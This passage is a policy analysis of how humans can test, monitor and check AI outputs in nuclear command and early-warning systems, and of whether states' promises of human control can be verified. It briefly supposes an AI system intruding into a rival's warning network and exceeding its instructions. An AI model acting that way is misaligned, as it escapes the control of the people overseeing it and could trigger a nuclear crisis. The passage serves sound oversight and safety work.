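Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05*, which is about −3. When *p* is small, *ln(1 − p)* is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p ≈ 3/n*

In *Estimating the chances of something that hasn't happened yet*, Cook (2010) explains this "rule of three" with the example of a reader who has found no typos in the first pages of a book. The reader can conclude that the rate of typos per page is probably less than 3 divided by the number of pages read, but not that there are none.

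Zero failures in 1,000 trials shows only that the failure rate is probably below 3 in 1,000. Showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure, and a single failure would raise the number needed to about 4.7 million. For one in a billion, *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) gives a figure of three billion trials.

The trials also have to resemble real use. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) defines a model's probability of failure by how often each input occurs in operation, so the same model has a different failure rate in a quiet year than in a war. According to *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), testers often start from existing cases that do not match operating conditions.

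A nuclear warning model that scores one infrared image every ten seconds would process three million images in less than a year, but consecutive images of the same cloud are hardly independent. A quiet year also contains no attack and perhaps no jamming, so the record would provide some evidence about false alarms in peacetime but none about missed attacks.

A simulator can produce any number of attacks, but the results apply only to the simulated world. If its designers left out sunlight reflected from clouds, three million clean runs would not show how the model handles it. Testers can also overestimate how many trials they have. If they create 3,000 scenarios and vary each one slightly 1,000 times, a flaw may appear in every version of a scenario or in none. Three million clean runs would then provide evidence closer to that of 3,000 independent trials, which gives an upper bound on the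 failure rate of about 1 in 1,000.

Testers also have to notice when the AI fails. When a side effect doesn't appear in a drug trial, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises medical researchers to ask how thoroughly the trial looked for harm. Similarly, a tester who approves AI summaries without reading the original reports may record failures as successes.

Testers could test each check separately. Showing that each of two checks fails less than 1 time in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials per check without a failure, and together the checks would let through about one error in a million. But the combined rate holds only if the checks fail independently, which shared training data or fusion software can prevent.

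Testers could also deliberately try to make the system fail, using jammed signals, forged data and situations unlike those in the training data. This finds faults that engineers can fix and limits that officers can learn, though it does not produce a failure rate. Participants in the 2026 meeting called AI models "spiky", meaning very good at some tasks and unexpectedly poor at others, and favoured repeated tests with engineers and operators closely involved. Updates add to the testing needed, because trials of the old version are only indirect evidence about the new one.

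No public method could show that an AI warning system will fail less than once in a million crises. Testers could honestly report a much weaker bound, such as 1 in 1,000 under specified conditions, and they should give commanders a list of the conditions that nobody tested.

### Exercises with planted errors

Trainers can measure how well people catch errors much more easily, because they can create as many errors as they need. In a planted-error exercise, they mix wrong AI outputs with right ones, without labels, and record which outputs each officer accepts or rejects and how long each decision takes. If a crew catches 80 of 100 planted errors, its true detection rate is probably between about 71 and 87 per cent. Even a crew that catches all 30 planted errors in a short exercise could still be missing 1 in 10 in the long run.

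Tests should also measure whether crews accept correct outputs, because a crew could catch every planted error by rejecting everything. The planted errors should include omissions, such as a launch that the filter dropped or a list of options that leaves out waiting. Some should arrive as ordinary staff reports with no sign that AI was involved, as the false report about the Chinese ship did.

*Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons*, a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, recommends testing AI systems with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure. A crew that does well at 10 a.m. might do much worse at 2:30 a.m., when the alarm of 3 June 1980 began.

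Planted errors can also keep officers checking. An officer who checks an accurate tool's summaries may find a real error only about every ten shifts, but two planted errors per shift would give the officer a visible reason to keep checking. However, officers may get good at spotting the trainers' errors and miss other kinds, or start rejecting too many correct outputs. Trainers would have to keep changing the errors and tell officers afterwards which ones they missed.

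Cadets in the West Point experiment gave more weight to an adviser described as well tested, so exercises should teach officers both how a tool fails and how often it succeeds.

Exercises can be dangerous. In November 1979, a test scenario entered NORAD's live warning display. Lin argues that an AI combining all early-warning data would almost certainly have mistaken the scenario for a real attack, because a realistic training tape contains all the sensor data a real attack would produce. Trainers should therefore plant false attack warnings only in a simulator with no connection to the live network. On live shifts, they should plant errors only in routine outputs that a supervisor can intercept. Crews in a simulator know that no missiles are coming, so their results probably overstate how well they would do in a real crisis.

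### What the display should show

An officer can reject an output more easily if the display shows where it came from, how uncertain it is and which sources disagree. The table shows how a display could present the invented false warning of forty missiles, 16 minutes after the supposed launch.

| Source | Result | Expected in a real attack |
|---|---|---|
| First infrared satellite | 40 plumes | 40 plumes |
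| Second infrared satellite, from another angle | No plumes | 40 plumes |
| Ground radars, all working | No tracks | Tracks by minute 15 |
| Fused assessment | Attack, 97 per cent confidence | Attack |

A leader who sees only the last row has no reason to doubt the warning. The other rows show that only one of several sensors supports it. The right-hand column matters because an empty radar screen is strong evidence against an attack only once the radars should have detected missiles.

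A confidence score such as 97 per cent should not appear without an explanation. The score is useful if it is calibrated, meaning that about 97 of every 100 outputs with that score are right. Testers can check this for vehicle labels by looking at the vehicles, but not for attack warnings, because there have been no nuclear missile attacks. For warnings, the display should therefore present the number as a score from simulations, not as the chance that missiles are coming. Casualty estimates should appear as a range.

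Links to the original reports and separate sensor results are more useful than an AI's explanation of its own output, because an officer can check them without trusting the model. An explanation written by a language model is another AI output that someone would have to check. Hays wants AI in NC3 to follow logic that people can trace step by step, but concedes that this gets harder as systems become more capable. Even experts often cannot fully explain why certain AI systems produce particular outputs, according to a background paper for the Federation of American Scientists' 2025 workshop.

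The order in which people see information also matters. In *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, Stein (2026) warns that when safety reviewers in civil nuclear power routinely see AI output before forming their own judgment, the way they review gradually changes, and the change is hard for them to notice. Stein adds that reviewers treat a system's failure to flag a problem as evidence that there is none, even when the system is simply unable to detect it. When there are hours to spare, an analyst could therefore write down a first judgment before seeing the AI's. In a warning centre, the display could instead show the separate sensor results a few seconds before the fused one, along with the kinds of attack that the software detects poorly.

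Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, warn that AI could overwhelm decision-makers with information in a crisis. A president with seven minutes to decide can take in only a few lines, so designers have to leave things off the display, and they should drop detail before they drop any sign that sources disagree.

For option planning, Hays suggests interfaces that present scenarios and their trade-offs instead of a yes-or-no choice, so that civilian leaders have room to explore diplomatic responses. Researchers could test such designs by showing different displays to similar groups of officers and comparing how many planted errors each group catches. Participants in the 2025 workshop agreed that more research was needed on how people react to the way AI analyses frame and present information.

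### Records of outputs and decisions

A useful record would contain the AI output, the time, the software version, the input data and any prompt. It would also show who accepted or rejected the output and what other evidence that person looked at. The AI should not be able to change the record, and the system should write it automatically because nobody will keep notes during an attack.

Part of the record should stay attached to the output. If the report about the Chinese ship had stated that a chatbot identified the cargo from the manifest, the officers planning the boarding would have known what to check. The statement would have to survive copying and rewriting, which is hard to ensure when staff move text between systems by hand.

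Records also help investigators. After the 1979 alarm, investigators could not reproduce the failure. Rerunning the same prompt may not reproduce a language model's error either, so the system has to keep the original output. Supervisors can also use the records to find problems before anything goes wrong. For example, if the records show that an officer accepted 5,000 summaries last year and opened the original reports for only 12 of them, the officer was not really checking the summaries, even if no one has found an error.

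A filter's record must include the readings it discarded, so that a person could examine a random sample each week. If a sample of 300 contained no real signal, the rule of three would suggest that fewer than 1 in 100 discarded readings were mistakes. That is a weak guarantee for a filter that discards millions, but the check would reveal a common fault.

Recording which officer made each decision can discourage officers from rejecting warnings. An officer who expects blame for rejecting a correct warning, but none for passing on a false one, will pass warnings on. To prevent this, commanders would have to treat both kinds of honest mistake alike, and promotion boards would have to accept the commanders' judgment that a mistake was honest.

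### A procedure that works without the AI

An officer can reject an AI output more easily if there is another way to do the job. If switching off the fusion software leaves the warning centre with no picture, the officer will probably keep using it even if it looks unreliable. Hays calls for "graceful degradation", meaning that a failure in one part reduces what the system can do without disabling the rest.

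To work without AI, a warning centre needs separate sensor displays, written thresholds for reporting an attack, and enough people to compare the results by hand. Crews would be slower and might track fewer objects. Commanders should know by how much, and they can only find out by running the centre without AI in exercises and measuring the difference.

Participants in the 2025 workshop worried that reliance on AI would weaken people's skills and critical thinking, and that staff might panic if the system failed. Officers learn to recognize ordinary sensor readings by examining thousands of them, and new officers won't learn this if software does the examining. The first officers to use the software can judge its outputs because they once did the work themselves, so early trials with experienced staff may overstate how well oversight will work ten years later.

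Regular shifts without AI would slow this loss. If every tenth shift were manual, a full-time officer would work about 20 of them a year. Nobody has published evidence on whether that is enough for warning crews. Manual shifts would also use some of the staff time that the AI was supposed to save, and a government that bought the software to cut staff will be reluctant to pay for them.

### Borrowing from nuclear power

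Saltini and Pan propose applying the methods of civil nuclear regulators, who have tried for decades to limit accidents too rare to observe, to nuclear command. Early rules for American reactors listed the safety equipment each reactor had to have. Beginning with the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, regulators also estimated how likely accidents were. In 1986 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission set a benchmark of less than one large radioactive release per million years of reactor operation. Operators gained more freedom in how they met such targets.

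For nuclear weapons, Saltini and Pan suggest a limit such as a 1 in 10,000,000 chance of accidental launch per year, whatever technology a state uses. Analysts would draw an event tree, a diagram that starts with a fault and branches at each safeguard according to whether it works. Their example begins with an AI hallucinating threat data. With invented numbers, the calculation might go as follows:

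- false threat data appear once in 10 years: 0.1 per year
- automatic checks miss them 1 time in 100: 0.001
- operators then miss them 1 time in 100: 0.00001
- the leader then orders a launch 1 time in 100: 0.0000001, or 1 in 10,000,000 per year

If the operators miss the error 1 time in 100, the result just meets the limit of 1 in 10 million per year. But if they see the same faulty fused picture that passed the automatic checks, they might miss the error half the time. The result would then be 1 in 200,000 per year, 50 times the limit.

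There is little reason to trust the final number. Showing that operators miss fewer than 1 false warning in 100 would take about 300 exercises without a miss, which is more than any president will take part in. Reactor engineers have failure records for pumps and valves, and they do not usually face an enemy trying to make several safeguards fail at once. Saltini and Pan acknowledge that the method handles human and organisational failures poorly, which is why reactor regulators still require several layers of protection. Saltini and Pan argue that the attempt would be worthwhile even if it failed, because it would show that a promise of human control is not enough.

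The event tree is more useful for comparing designs. In the example, giving operators a separate sensor feed reduces the risk by a factor of 50, while halving the AI's hallucination rate reduces it by a factor of 2. These factors also depend on estimates, but the gap between them is large enough that the ranking would hold even if the estimates were considerably wrong.

Civil regulators also lack a finished method for AI that the military could copy. Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) describes an international project in which participants worked through a mock safety case for AI that monitors power plants. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) scheduled the seventh workshop in its series on data science and AI regulation for September 2026, and the regulatory and technical questions were still open for discussion.

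### Who would do the checking

The memo published by the Federation of American Scientists proposes a standard risk assessment for AI in NC3 and in the upkeep of nuclear warheads. STRATCOM, two Pentagon policy offices, the research agency DARPA and the National Nuclear Security Administration would write it jointly. It would cover false content that a model presents with confidence, people's excessive trust in the model, and attacks on its data or code. STRATCOM and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office would then carry out the assessments. That office and DARPA would also join the Nuclear Weapons Council, which approves military requirements and trade-offs for the arsenal, so that the council would consider AI risks alongside other modernisation decisions.

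The proposal would fill a gap, since participants in the 2025 workshop knew of no agreed American guidance or metrics for judging where AI should enter NC3. Its weakness is that STRATCOM would help to write the test, run it and use the systems that passed. The memo gives no outside body the power to reject a system, whereas a reactor operator needs a licence from a separate regulator. The memo also does not specify what result would disqualify a system.

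Fail-safe reviews offer more independence. The term "fail-safe" comes from engineering, and one of its first known uses in nuclear operations was in a 1958 US Air Force memorandum describing a plan for bombers to take off but not continue to their targets without a further order. *Guarding the unthinkable* (Berghofer, 2025) reports that only the United States is known to have carried out comprehensive reviews of such safeguards. An independent commission did the first between 1990 and 1992, and at least one concrete change followed, when the navy added coded control devices to its Trident submarine missiles in the late 1990s. Congress required a second review in 2022. People from outside the nuclear enterprise, with access to classified information, conducted both.

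In September 2026, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* called for every nuclear-armed state to conduct a new generation of fail-safe reviews that account for AI. The article argues that AI may have undermined three assumptions behind earlier reviews: that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgment is central to decisions, and that technologies can be adequately tested. It adds that AI already supports intelligence analysis, targeting and cyber operations, so a review limited to the launch system would miss much of what could mislead a leader.

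This is a strong argument for a wider review, which a state can conduct without negotiating with anyone. But the American reviews were three decades apart, and the locks on the Trident missiles came years after the first review ended. A commercial AI model might change several times in a year. A full review every few years would therefore need smaller ones in between, for instance whenever a model or its task changes.

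### Secrecy and delay

The results of the second American review are not public. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *U.S. Nuclear Policies for a Safer World* reports that the review ended in 2024 and that Congress was briefed, while Berghofer assumed in October 2025 that no briefing had yet occurred. When even specialists disagree about the briefing, outsiders cannot know whether anyone has acted on the findings.

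Some of this secrecy is justified, because an enemy could use a list of the errors that warning crews usually miss to deceive them. But secrecy also separates people who need to work together. A company, for example, may not be allowed to see the data on which its own model failed. Participants at the 2026 meeting heard that AI developers often know little about nuclear operations, while policymakers often do not understand what current models can and cannot do. Hays adds that AI is harder to explain and audit when software is proprietary and when excessive compartmentalisation limits each person to a small part of the secret information.

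Governments could publish their testing methods and keep the results secret. Perry World House notes that the standards and testing practices for commercial AI are already partly public. Berghofer cites France as an example of openness about safeguards in general. The French defence code sets out who is responsible for nuclear security and separates that chain of responsibility from the one that carries out orders, and officials report to parliament. Reviewers with security clearance could examine what governments don't publish.

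Delay is the other main objection. According to the report on the 2026 meeting, the Pentagon has an "AI-first" strategy that treats adoption as a race. Every test described here would slow adoption. Tests can also exclude systems that would have made people safer. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) warns that its certification method, which uses a conservative formula called Hoeffding's inequality, may reject systems that are safe enough. With that formula, showing a failure rate below one in a million would take about 1.5 trillion trials without a failure, instead of three million.

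The harm caused by delay depends on the use. If a maintenance tool predicts failures better than the present schedule, each year of testing allows breakdowns that it could have prevented, and an engineer can catch most of its mistakes. For attack warning, the existing sensors and crews remain in place during testing. Perry World House also argues that armed forces take years to absorb new technology. If so, much of the testing could take place while the military is still replacing the old equipment on which the AI would have to run.

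## What states have promised and whether it can be verified

A government can test its own AI and train its own officers, but it cannot do either for its rivals, so it must rely mostly on their promises. Several nuclear-armed states have promised to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, usually in a sentence or two. For AI outputs, the main question is whether a promise covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons or also the information used to make it.

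### Informing a decision and making it

Nuclear-armed states made their broadest promises first. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the US government promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the promise to warnings, assessments and lists of options. Britain, France and the United States made nearly the same promise, of "human control and involvement", in a joint paper for that year's review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In its own 2022 policy on military AI, Britain also promised to keep "human political control" of its nuclear weapons however it uses AI. That wording establishes who is in charge but does not clearly cover the information software gives that person.

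Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, compares recent American and Chinese statements with one from November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need for human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons". China's joining the United States in this promise was valuable, but the wording doesn't cover the information leaders use to make that decision. Both countries would still have kept the promise if AI had written the entire assessment that persuaded a leader to launch.

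Congress put a related principle into law the next month, when the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025 made it American policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. The act mentions how the weapons function, the validation of communications from command authorities, and the principle that carrying out a president's decision requires positive human action. These all concern the weapons or an order the president has already given. A false warning misleads the president before any order exists, so the act covers it only if read broadly.

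The act is also a statement of policy, with no penalty for ignoring it. A bill that Markey, Lieu and others introduced in 2023 would have gone further by barring federal spending on launching a nuclear weapon with an autonomous system that is not under meaningful human control.

The Pentagon reaffirmed human control in February 2026, which suggests that the policy survived the change of president in 2025. But neither the Pentagon's statement nor the 2022 review binds later administrations.

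### What Trump and Xi agreed

Trump and Xi discussed AI at two meetings in the autumn of 2026. After the first, in Washington in September, the White House announced a US-China dialogue on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, and a communication channel for incidents. According to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua's *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (2026), Xi proposed more talks on AI's risks and benefits and said that humans must keep control of the technology. He did not mention nuclear weapons.

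The second meeting took place in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed humans "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". Lawder and Chiacu also quote him as saying that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions".

The Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting is different. In *习近平会见美国总统特朗普*, Yang and Wang (2026) report for Xinhua that Xi called on the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always stays under human control. They present this as Xi's own view and don't connect it with military decisions or nuclear weapons. The agreement they report is an action plan for "constructive strategic stability". Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasts the two leaders' approaches and reports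 Trump's warning that regulation could hamper innovation.

Bessent may still be right, since official accounts of such meetings rarely include everything. But the evidence for the understanding is so far mainly one American official's television interview. No joint text seems to have appeared, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

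If Bessent's words are accurate, the new understanding is wider than the one from 2024 because it also covers conventional operations. This could help prevent nuclear war, since an AI-directed conventional strike on a missile base might start a nuclear crisis. But the new understanding is also weaker, because Biden and Xi spoke of human control and Bessent only of human involvement. An officer who pressed a button to confirm an AI's choice of target would be involved but might control very little. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could publish a firmer statement.

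### The General Assembly's demand

In resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), the UN General Assembly demanded "human control and oversight" of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI, for as long as nuclear weapons exist. It urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies affirming this and ruling out systems that start decisions on nuclear use by themselves. It also asked these states to tell others how they carry out such policies, as far as national security allows.

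The General Assembly resolution's demand is broader than any promise by a nuclear-armed state because it applies to whole systems. The preamble also mentions hallucinations and misleading outputs as possible causes of accidental nuclear use. But resolutions of this kind are not legally binding, even when they use the word "demands".

The Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, six nuclear-armed states voted against it (the United States, Russia, Britain, France, North Korea and Israel), as did Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. The other three nuclear-armed states, India, Pakistan and China, abstained.

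Mennesson and Harjani of RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, summarise the reasons these governments gave. France, Britain and the United States objected that the text did not reflect the potential benefits of AI for NC3. Russia thought the nuclear-armed states should discuss the subject among themselves before the Assembly did. China's reasons resembled those of the other nuclear powers. Pakistan argued that the text left out risks outside NC3 and differences in how nuclear-armed states run their systems and what they disclose.

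The Western objection is accurate about the text, which mentions benefits of AI only for disarmament. But it is a poor reason to oppose human oversight, because beneficial AI needs oversight too. France and Britain also voted against a resolution whose preamble quotes their own promise about "informing and executing" decisions. Mennesson and Harjani suspect that nuclear-armed states wanted to avoid the expectations that even a non-binding resolution can create, which seems a more convincing explanation. Pakistan's first point is good, since the false report about the Chinese ship came from an analyst's chatbot, not an NC3 system.

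*U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the United States also complained about a "global governance regime" for AI in a separate vote, on a companion resolution about military AI in general. The United States had supported a similar text a year earlier.

Resolution 80/23 put the subject on the agenda for the Assembly's 2026 session. No report of a vote on a successor resolution seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

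| Commitment | Wording | Legal force | Does it cover AI outputs that inform a decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US posture review, 2022 | Human "in the loop" for "informing and executing" | National policy | Yes, if critical |
| US, British and French paper, 2022 | "Human control and involvement" for the same actions | Political promise | Yes, if critical |
| British AI policy, 2022 | "Human political control" of the weapons | National policy | Unclear |
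| Biden and Xi, 2024 | "Human control" over the decision | Political promise | No |
| US defence act, fiscal 2025 | Positive human action to carry out a decision | Statute, as a statement of policy | Hardly |
| Resolution 80/23, 2025 | "Human control and oversight" of NC3 | Not binding | Yes, within NC3 |
| Trump and Xi, 2026, according to Bessent | Humans "always involved" in military decisions | Unpublished understanding | No |

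Even a promise about "informing" may achieve less than it seems to. In the hypothetical false warning of forty missiles, the government would have kept its 2022 promise even if a warning officer had forwarded the merged picture with one click, because a human would have been in the loop for an action critical to informing the president. The word "critical" is also open to interpretation. Nobody would have called the analyst's report about a ship's cargo critical to a nuclear decision when the analyst wrote it, but it might have become so if the boarding had led to a war.

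### Why a rival cannot check

Nuclear arms control has mostly limited things that inspectors can count. The New START treaty between the United States and Russia, which expired in February 2026 without a successor, allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. Missiles and bombers are large and slow to build, so an inspector can be fairly sure that a count will still be correct the next day.

Software is different. To confirm that humans control a rival's AI outputs, inspectors would have to establish:

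1. which software the rival uses, and with what settings;
2. that the machines in its command centres really run that software;
3. that nobody changes it after the inspectors leave;
4. that no hidden machine does the same job in another way;
5. that the people who approve the outputs actually check them.

No government would willingly show a rival the code of its warning system, because the code would help the rival deceive it. Cryptographic hashes could help a little. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a file, and changing even one character of the file almost certainly changes the hash. Inspectors could record the hash of an approved model and compare it on later visits without reading the model itself. They would still have to trust the equipment that computed the hash, and they would learn nothing about machines they didn't know existed.

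The rival could also switch its system from "wait for approval" to "act unless stopped" by changing one setting. The rival might do this in a crisis, when the promise would matter most and no inspector would be present.

Inspectors would find it even harder to verify whether people check the outputs. If an officer opened the original reports for only 12 of 5,000 summaries in a year, even the officer's commander might not know. During an inspection, officers would presumably read all the original reports.

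The narrow promise about launch decisions is somewhat easier to support with evidence. If a missile cannot launch until two people turn keys or enter a code, a state could in principle show visitors the equipment, though this would not rule out a hidden way to bypass it. A state has no such equipment to show for a summary that a language model wrote the previous week. Rivals can therefore offer the least proof about outputs of this kind, which are also the most likely to mislead a leader.

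### Procedures, tests and red lines

Lonergan points out that the dialogue and incident channel announced in September 2026 have no means of enforcement or verification, so they are not arms control. She judges them as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and help them communicate. This is a fairer test, and a measure can pass it even if a state determined to cheat would get away with it.

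One step is to agree on what the promises mean. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) describes proposals by Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University. Both take part in the unofficial dialogue that produced the parallel American and Chinese glossaries. Jiang wants the two countries to share a definition of "meaningful human control" so that they cannot use the same words to justify different amounts of autonomy.

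Governments could exchange descriptions of their procedures. Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that agreements must turn the principle of human launch authority into operational safeguards. A government might declare, for example, that no attack warning reaches its leader until an officer has compared the separate results from satellites and radars. Rivals could not confirm this directly, but a leaked manual or a defector could show that it was false. It is hard to imagine a document that would disprove a promise of "human control". A government that cared about being caught would therefore have some reason not to make the specific promise falsely, and rivals would have some reason to believe it.

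Exchanging procedures would be useful even if every government were honest, because officers who learned how another country confirms a warning might notice a gap in their own procedures.

States could also agree on how to test AI without sharing the results. Perry World House argues that governments could refer to commercial AI standards in an agreement without mentioning secret programmes, because those standards are partly public. Each country might promise to give its warning crews a planted-error exercise of an agreed length every year, and announce when they have completed it. It could also announce when it has completed a fail-safe review of the kind the Nuclear Threat Initiative recommends.

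A common objection is that AI changes too quickly for any agreement to last. Perry World House points out that armed forces absorb new technology slowly. That is a convincing reply in the case of warning centres, but less so in the case of staff officers, who can start using a new chatbot in an afternoon.

Perry World House sees more potential in agreements on AI and nuclear weapons than in many other areas of arms control. It doubts that Cold War treaties can be adapted to three nuclear "peers", and wants proposals that both Beijing and different political leaders in Washington might accept.

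Sisson and Jiang also propose limits on cyberattacks. Sisson argues that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's NC3 or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang would rule out autonomous attacks on nuclear command systems. These limits would protect command oversight directly, because an intruder in a warning network could corrupt the independent evidence an officer relies on. They are also a little easier to monitor than limits on a state's own NC3, since the victim might detect a breach. But the victim might not be able to tell whether a person ordered the attack or an AI system exceeded its instructions.

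Neither government has publicly endorsed these proposals, and both may struggle to find the right people to negotiate them. In China, the foreign ministry's arms control department covers both AI and nuclear weapons, while the United States divides responsibility among the National Security Council, the State Department, the Pentagon and other bodies.

### Reporting AI incidents

The incident channel is the most concrete result of the US-China talks so far. Both governments announced the channel and faster work on military crisis communications after the September summit, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Bessent said beforehand that the aim was to move from "opaque to more transparency". The American wording that Lonergan quotes does not define an incident.

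A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union is a good precedent for a commitment without inspections. The two countries agreed to notify each other immediately if their warning systems detected unidentified objects, or signs of interference, that could create a risk of nuclear war.

How much would such a message help? Suppose an AI system from China breaks into an American warning network, and analysts in Washington put the chance that Beijing ordered it at 20 per cent. If the intrusion was an accident, Beijing would admit this within a day 90 per cent of the time. If it was deliberate, Beijing would falsely call it an accident half the time. (These numbers are invented.)

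- message arrives: 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 for a deliberate attack, against 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 for an accident, so the chance that it was deliberate falls to about 12 per cent
- no message arrives: 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 for a deliberate attack, against 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 for an accident, so the chance rises to about 56 per cent

The message helps only modestly, because a guilty government might send it too. It would help more if it included something an attacker would not want to give away, such as instructions for shutting down the intruding system.

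Silence has the larger effect in this example, and it could easily mislead. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, quoted by AsiaOne, notes that Chinese officials refused to answer American calls about the "spy balloon" in February 2023. She says nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the United States until the top leadership has decided on a response, which may take days. If Beijing would stay silent for the first day after nearly every accident or attack, its silence wouldn't help distinguish one from the other, and the estimate would stay at about 20 per cent. A president who expected the channel to work might still take the silence as a sign of guilt.

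A partial remedy would be to let duty officers send a standard message saying that their government is still investigating. Jiang lists this as one use of his proposed hotline. The message commits the sender to nothing, so even a cautious bureaucracy might authorise it in advance. The receiving side also has to pass messages on to the people watching the screens, which apparently did not happen with Norway's rocket notice in 1995.

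The channel will probably work better for some incidents than for others. A government has an obvious reason to explain an AI system found in a rival's network. It has much less reason to admit that its leader almost believed a false attack warning from its own software, because this would reveal a weakness. It might admit this only if the rival had already noticed the government's bombers starting their engines.

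### Promises that nobody can verify

Some people would conclude that states should not accept limits they cannot verify. If the other side cheated, the honest side would give up something useful that the other kept, and the agreement might make the honest side less watchful. The usual example is the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 without any means of verification. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded a huge secret weapons programme. Lin makes a milder version of this argument, doubting that states will ever agree on such limits for AI.

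The history of biological weapons also supports the opposite view. President Nixon renounced them in 1969, before there was any treaty, partly because the United States had little use for them. When American officials later suspected the Soviet Union of cheating, they did not restart their own programme. Doing so would not have made Americans safer, even though the Soviet cheating was dangerous.

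The case for restraint looks similar for AI in nuclear decisions, because a state that removes human checks is exposed to its own system's mistakes. In the earlier illustration, an automatic response system whose sensors shared 1 in 100 false alarms would start a war by mistake about once every 114 years. If one state built such a system, the chance of an accidental war over 30 years would be about 23 per cent. If its rival built another with the same error rate to keep up, the chance would rise to about 41 per cent.

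This reasoning would fail if human checks were so slow that an enemy could destroy a country's forces before anyone responded, but that is mainly a problem for states without missile submarines at sea.

Leaders may also want to keep control of nuclear weapons for reasons that have little to do with their rivals. Lonergan notes that China sees AI as a risk to the security of the regime and the party as well as to international security. A party that worries about losing control of AI is unlikely to let it control the nuclear arsenal, whether or not other states can verify this.

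Self-interest gives states less reason to oversee AI outputs that inform decisions than to keep AI from launching nuclear weapons by itself. A leader can easily see the danger of an autonomous launch, but an AI summary saves staff time every day, and its errors may stay hidden for years. Governments also have reason to think that faster intelligence and planning would help them in a conventional war. They are therefore most likely to neglect human oversight of the outputs that the 2024 and 2026 understandings leave out and that rivals are least able to inspect.

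The United States, Britain and France could at least define which actions they regard as "critical to informing" a nuclear decision, and which checks a person must make before passing on an AI output. They could do this without waiting for Russia or China, and would need to settle the same questions to train their own officers.
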